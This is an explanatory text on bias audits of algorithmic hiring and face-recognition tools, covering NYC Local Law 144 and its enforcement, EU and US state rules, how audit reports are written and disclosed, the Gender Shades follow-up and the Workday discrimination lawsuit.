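The table lists 205 Hispanic men and 190 Hispanic women, 395 people in total, of whom the tool selected 172. But the row for all Hispanic applicants lists 408 people and 204 selected. The full tables for sex and for combined groups both add up to 2,571 applicants and 1,222 selected, so the mistake is almost certainly in the Hispanic row. Correcting it lowers the selection rate for Hispanic applicants from 50% to 43.5% and their impact ratio from 0.97 to 0.84, which moves them from second place among the seven racial and ethnic groups to last. The error is in the city's own example for employers, and readers can find it only because the rules require the counts.

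Black men have a ratio of 0.806, which passes the 0.8 test, but the gap between them and white men has a z-score of about 2.5. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap, though less unlikely after allowing for the number of comparisons. Native American women have the only ratio in the example below 0.8, but this may be due to chance, because the group has 17 people and selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. They are also under 2% of the data, so an auditor could leave their ratio out, and the audit would then have no ratio below 0.8.

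Finally, the sex or race of 250 people is unknown. If the share of Black people among them is the same as in the rest of the data, about 38 of them are Black. The impact ratio for Black applicants would be 0.77 if the tool rejected all 38 and 0.94 if it selected them all. The table doesn't show how many of the 250 the tool selected, so the reader can't narrow this range.

### What an employer's silence proves

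For Wright and colleagues' study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Wright and colleagues could count the employers that complied, but they couldn't tell how many of the remaining 95% or so broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use automated tools, or may have decided that its tool doesn't have enough influence to count. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, which would break the law if it was using the tool. An outsider can't distinguish between these cases, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

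Some employers may have nothing to publish because they avoid the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some to do so, even though the city wasn't enforcing it.

The employers that do publish their audits are probably not typical. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with bad audit results therefore has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the audits that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. That could mean that most hiring tools treat groups similarly, or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

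### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work at the ACLU, spent more than a year looking for audits. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier collection, in which 4% of ratios were below 0.8. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, at least one will be below it about 56% of the time. So the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

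Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. On that assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure was 28%, which still makes many of the good results doubtful.

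Some audits contained almost no evidence about the tool. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools appeared to include results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers is legal and would plausibly explain the overlap, but it prevents JetBlue applicants from telling how much of the audit is about JetBlue. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the jobs involved in 62% of the audits.

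Auditors didn't always follow simple rules either. The city requires them to calculate impact ratios by dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was. The law also requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use, but the researchers found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two without a saved copy of the old one.

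### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

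The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Some companies may have had more than one. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits.) The review therefore found problems among employers that had at least tried to comply, but did not cover those that had published no audit.

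The department told the Comptroller there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had received few complaints, but that is weak evidence of compliance. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Candidates also can't complain about a tool if they don't know an employer used it on them.

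Part of the problem was that the city gave the job to an agency without the relevant skills. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council, in the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that the department had largely failed to use it.

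The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

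### New York in 2026

The department has since become more ambitious. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has given the department more money and staff, and it now has a Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine planned to regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws.

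These changes make enforcement more likely, but they don't change who has to publish an audit. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithms and hiring tools affect the city's own employees, but it leaves Local Law 144 unchanged.

### Audits and self-assessment in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than New York's law by requiring auditors to reach a verdict. Under Article 37, the auditor of a very large platform or search engine gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not simply positive, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so, whereas an employer in New York can publish a bad result without explaining it.

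However, the Act has no equivalent of the impact ratio. The audit covers a platform's compliance with many duties, including its duty to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A favourable audit opinion is therefore much less specific than a table of selection rates, and readers can't check it by recalculating the figures.

The EU's AI Act treats software for recruiting and selecting workers, including software that targets job advertisements, as high-risk. The duties for such systems are now due to apply from December 2027. Providers will have to examine their training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation, and complete a "conformity assessment" before putting a system on the market.

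The provider of hiring software carries out that assessment itself. Article 43 prescribes internal control, so the Act requires internal testing but no external audit. The article provides for outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly for biometric systems such as remote face recognition, and even those providers can choose to assess themselves if they have fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. Regulators can still inspect the documents of a hiring software provider, but applicants will have no independent test results.

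### What other US states require

Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the law doesn't require an audit. New York City's law, by contrast, requires employers to measure a gap but doesn't forbid one. An Illinois employer that never tests its software could break the law without knowing, and a rejected applicant would struggle to find the evidence.

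Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify candidates and explain what data the tool uses. It doesn't require audits, but courts can consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

From 2028, a separate Illinois law on the safety of the most capable AI models will also require annual independent audits of the companies that build them, known as large frontier developers. These audits will examine how a developer manages catastrophic risks, so they are unlikely to show whether an employer's software rejects more women than men.

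### The federal retreat from adverse impact

Local Law 144 leaves other laws to deal with tools that audits show to be discriminatory. When the city wrote its rules, the federal government was a likely enforcer of those laws. As late as April 2024, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other agencies, affirmed that existing civil rights law applied to automated systems and warned that such systems can discriminate because their data correlate with protected characteristics.

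The federal government has since reversed its position. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, and the Justice Department went further in its 2026 opinion against the four-fifths rule. A federal case based only on a gap in selection rates is now unlikely.

The underlying civil rights law is still in force, though. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law remains one of the few tools for holding employers accountable when automated systems violate workers' rights. Burrows thinks the law's standard for any screening method, whether it measures what the job requires, is still the right one. New York's Commission on Human Rights can also enforce the city's ban on discrimination.

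The federal retreat could also affect the audits, because the city's rules take their categories of race and sex from the EEO-1 form, the workforce report that the EEOC has proposed to abolish. If the EEOC abolishes the form, the city may have to write its own definitions to keep the audit requirement clear.

### Whether a weak mandate is better than none

Critics worry that a law like New York's makes bad systems look respectable. Gerchick and colleagues found news reports from 2023 claiming that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required. One vendor claimed that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently didn't include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown,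 and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Claims that a tool passed an independent audit required by law can do harm. An applicant who reads such a claim may not challenge a rejection, and a legislator may think the problem of algorithmic injustice is solved.

The law has made companies publish evidence they used to keep private. HireVue required a non-disclosure agreement for access to ORCAA's report, but employers that use its tools for covered decisions in New York now have to publish counts and selection rates. Gerchick and colleagues could show how much the missing data mattered because the law requires a count of the people left out. The Comptroller could check the department's work because audits had been published.

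The case for keeping the mandate seems stronger, as long as nobody treats its audits as certificates. Most of the misleading claims came from companies and auditors overstating what their figures showed, and outsiders could challenge these claims because the figures were published. Repealing the law would remove those figures, but vendors could still commission private audits and advertise the results.

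The record will be of limited use until the city closes the gaps in it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public register in a standard format, keep old versions available, and identify the version of the tool. They also want auditors to examine more groups. These changes would make the published audits much easier to compare, but they wouldn't reveal which employers had wrongly decided they didn't need one. To identify those employers, the city would have to make employers declare the screening tools they use and explain why any tool falls outside the law.

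## Publishing the findings and getting the system changed

Most auditors can't change the systems they test, so they have to persuade others to act on their findings. The audited party will often look for reasons to dismiss the findings.

### What a report should contain

Readers should be able to tell exactly what the auditors tested and how far the result applies. This invented summary shows how little space that takes:

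> Between 2 and 13 March 2026, the auditors tested version 4.2 of a résumé screener through an ordinary customer account with default settings. A charitable foundation paid for the work, and the vendor had no say over the text. For each of 4,000 job postings, the auditors sent a pair of applications that were identical except that one had a white name and the other a Black name. The screener advanced 52.0% of the white-named applications and 50.5% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 1.5 percentage points (95% interval: 0.7 to 2.3). In 180 pairs it advanced only the white-named application, and in 120 only the Black-named one. The audit did not test for disability discrimination or examine what recruiters do with the results.

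The version and dates help applicants work out whether the result applies to the software that rejected them. Using an ordinary account gave the vendor less opportunity to prepare special answers. A statistician can recalculate the interval from the two counts of disagreements. The last sentence makes it harder for the vendor to cite the audit as evidence that the screener treats disabled people fairly.

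The full report should add the names, prompts and job postings, and explain which cases the auditors excluded. It should also list every comparison they made, because readers who see only the significant gaps can't judge how many arose by chance. If the audit used records of real people, the auditors can publish counts for each group instead of individual records, and combine any counts small enough to identify someone.

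An audit report should also ask for specific action. Birhane and colleagues found that audits had more effect when they named a target and said what it should do. Journalists and regulators can follow up a demand such as "The vendor should repeat this test on its current version and publish the result by September," but not a general appeal such as "Companies should take bias seriously."

### Whether to tell the company first

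Security researchers often report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish, so that attackers can't exploit it in the meantime. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation that Joy Buolamwini founded, has published a report on what people who look for algorithmic harms can learn from this practice.

The case for secrecy is weaker in discrimination audits. An attacker gains little from learning that a screener favours men, while a woman it rejected may want to challenge the decision. Delaying publication can also leave people exposed to a known fault. British ministers knew about the bias in the police's face recognition software for more than a year before the government published the test.

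Telling a company about the findings before publishing them gives it a chance to point out mistakes, and sometimes leads to cooperation. The manufacturer of the health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied confirmed their result on its own data and helped them test a fix. But a company may also quietly change its product and then call the audit out of date, or use the time to threaten a lawsuit.

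A sensible compromise is for the auditor to finish the test, save dated copies of the outputs, and then send the company the findings with a fixed publication date. Both outside studies of pymetrics gave the company 30 days. The date should not depend on the company's agreement, and the auditor should publish the company's reply alongside the findings. If people face immediate and serious harm, such as wrongful arrest, the auditor should allow much less time.

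### Preparing for the usual rebuttals

Companies tend to make the same few objections, so auditors can prepare for them before they begin testing.

Amazon said the ACLU's test used the wrong settings. To prepare for this objection, an auditor should ask real users which settings they use, then test those as well as the default and recommended ones.

A company may object that the auditor tested an old version of its system, so auditors should record the version they test and repeat a small part of the test just before publication. If customers still use the old version, as the British police did with Cognitec's software, the result still matters to the people the software affects. If the company says the new version is better, the auditor can ask for access to run the same test on it.

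The company may object that the data were unrepresentative. The auditor should compare the test cases with the people the system normally handles, and check whether the result holds in different parts of the sample, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they analysed the South African portraits separately. The company often has the records that would settle the question, so the auditor should ask for them in writing and publish the company's answer.

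The objection that people make the final decision may be correct, but it doesn't refute a finding about the software's recommendations. An auditor making a claim about jobs or arrests also needs evidence of how often people follow those recommendations.

### The follow-up to Gender Shades

*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) examined what happened after an audit publicly named companies. *Gender Shades* had named Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the company behind Face++. In August 2018 the researchers ran the same portraits of politicians through those companies' updated products. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered.

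All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% and fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, leaving all three at about 17% or below. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%. These two companies were not named in the audit, and their products performed much as the named companies' products had before it.

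This suggests, but does not prove, that naming the companies made a difference, especially since the biggest improvement was for the group that *Gender Shades* had highlighted. Nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products on these portraits in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies may already have been planning updates. They were also not chosen at random, and five companies are too few to average out the differences between them.

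The improvement may also not extend far beyond the portraits tested, because the researchers used the same ones both times. A developer could have tuned its product to photographs like these without improving it as much on others. A stronger study would test many companies, publicly name a random half of them, and later retest them all on new photographs, but few auditors would want to withhold their findings about the other half.

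### Whose audits have consequences

Birhane and colleagues judged journalists' audits the most effective of the kinds they compared. Work by ProPublica and The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, helped lead to a settlement with the US Justice Department that required Facebook to stop using its "special audience" tool for housing advertisements.

Campaigners and lawyers also got governments to stop using some algorithms, often by going to court. The ACLU won an injunction that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped end the Home Office's use of an algorithm that sorted visa applications.

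The effects of consultants' audits were mostly unclear. HireVue, for example, stopped analysing applicants' faces after ORCAA's audit, but by then a privacy group had also complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

Most academic audits had no clear consequences. Birhane and colleagues think this is because academics usually aim to publish a paper, so they concentrate on measurement and put less effort into finding out what harms people, telling the public or organising a campaign. Academics also rarely demand specific changes or involve the people affected. Unlike most academic audits, *Gender Shades* named its targets and attracted wide attention.

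The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between academics and everyone else. The researchers collected 341 academic papers, including many obscure ones, but examined only two of the most prominent newsrooms, whose failures are less visible. They also counted media coverage as an effect, which favours journalists. An academic audit can also take years to have an effect, or provide the method for a journalist's investigation. The evidence shows what successful audits have in common better than it shows how often each kind succeeds.

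Birhane and colleagues think an audit's success depends largely on its goals, target, scope and communication. Academics can copy successful journalists, for example by working with a campaign group that knows which official to approach.

### The lawsuit against Workday

A court can order a company to change its software, but someone first has to obtain evidence the court will accept. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI hiring tools and was rejected every time, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

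Mobley's record alone can't show discrimination. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Someone with those odds each time would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. But people's chances differ, and among millions of applicants some will have a record like his through bad luck, so the case needs evidence about groups.

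Workday argues that employers make the decisions. The court let the case proceed because employers had plausibly delegated to Workday the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make the company their "agent", as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the plaintiffs have to show disparate impact.

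In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to sue Workday together for age discrimination. More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

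### What the plaintiffs could obtain

Plaintiffs in a US lawsuit can demand evidence that an ordinary auditor could never get, but attorney-client privilege can block them. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that this privilege protected Workday's own bias tests, so the company did not have to hand them over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were done for legal advice, and that the company had not given the data to a regulator. Judge Lin upheld the ruling in June.

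The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the company had no legal right to demand it from them. The plaintiffs can request the data from each employer, but some employers have told them to get it from Workday. The plaintiffs' lawyers received a list of customers in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any outside party by January 2026, according to an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

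The plaintiffs won access to the reports Workday files with the government about its own workforce. The magistrate judge considered these relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. The reports may show what Workday knew about gaps between groups, but they can't show how the software treated applicants at thousands of other employers.

### How audit evidence can help either side

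Judge Lin has said that statistics can prove the overall effect of a single policy even if the effect varies between employers, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Workday replies that there is no single policy. The case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

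Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. This proves little, because most applications to any employer fail. A useful analysis would compare the gap in outcomes between groups at employers that used the features with the gap at employers that did not, for similar jobs. Comparing the same employers before and after they switched a feature on would be even better. A wider gap afterward would support the plaintiffs, while an unchanged gap would support Workday.

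The plaintiffs don't yet seem to have the data to do this for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it. The 15,000 people who joined the lawsuit can give their ages, but that isn't enough, because an auditor also needs data on the applicants who succeeded.

Workday could try to defend itself with its own bias tests. It told ITPro, in *The claims in the suit are false*, that it tests its products "rigorously" to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. But if it relied on favourable results in court, it could lose the right to keep the underlying data secret, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for lawyers who defend employers.

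The same newsletter advises companies to separate the tests they run to get legal advice from those they run to comply with regulations. This is reasonable advice, and confidentiality may encourage some companies to look for problems they would otherwise ignore. But separating the tests also lets a company publish the narrow test that a law requires and keep a more thorough one secret. This privilege does not cover an independent auditor's published report, so either side in a lawsuit can use the report, although the other side can still challenge its methods.

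### Repeating the audit

An audit describes a system at a single point in time. By August 2018, the error rates in *Gender Shades* no longer described the current product of any company it named. A result can also become outdated when the model stays the same, because an employer may change the cut-off or start to attract different applicants.

Auditors should repeat the test after every major update and at regular intervals in between. Keeping some test cases the same makes the results comparable over time. Auditors should replace the others each time and keep the new ones secret, so that the developer can't tune the system to them.

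Continuous monitoring checks decisions as the system makes them, so it can catch within weeks a fault that a yearly audit would miss for months. But frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If a company tests for a gap every month at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and no gap exists, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold to about 2.9 cuts that to about 5%, but detecting a real gap then takes more cases.

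Monitoring requires constant access to the company's records, so the company's own staff usually have to do it. An outsider can still check their calculations and be given the right to see every alarm. In the US settlement over Facebook's housing advertisements, the consultancy Guidehouse acted as an "independent third-party reviewer".

Repeat audits make a paid auditor's conflict of interest worse, because an auditor who reports a serious fault may lose several years of future work. That strengthens the case for a regulator to choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund, which it could finance with a fee on vendors. Journalists and academics with their own funding would still be needed, because they can investigate systems the regulator has overlooked. Companies can also reward outsiders for finding faults, as Twitter did in 2021, when it released the code of its photo-cropping system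 and offered cash prizes for evidence of bias.

### Six recommendations from 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations after they surveyed 152 people involved in auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Only 56 of those surveyed had worked on an audit themselves, and most were in the United States or Europe. The recommendations therefore say little about what auditors elsewhere think. Governments have adopted some of them in part:

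| Recommendation | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Require independent audits against clear standards | New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools but sets no passing score. The EU requires audits of very large platforms and search engines. |
| Tell people when an algorithm is involved in a decision about them | New York City requires this for the hiring tools its law covers. Connecticut will require it from October 2027. |
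| Require auditors' main findings to be open to review | New York City requires a public summary but not the underlying data. |
| Consider real-world harm, and set up a standard way to report it | New York City's law does not require this. |
| Involve the people most likely to be harmed | New York City's law does not require this, though auditors such as Eticas do it voluntarily. |
| Evaluate auditors, and perhaps accredit them | New York City does not approve auditors. The EU sets conditions on platform auditors' independence. |

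The recommendations did not cause all of these changes. New York's council passed its law the year before they appeared.

Lawmakers have made more progress on publishing figures than on hearing from the people affected. The lack of a standard way to report harm is a particular problem for auditors, who often rely on complaints to decide what to test.
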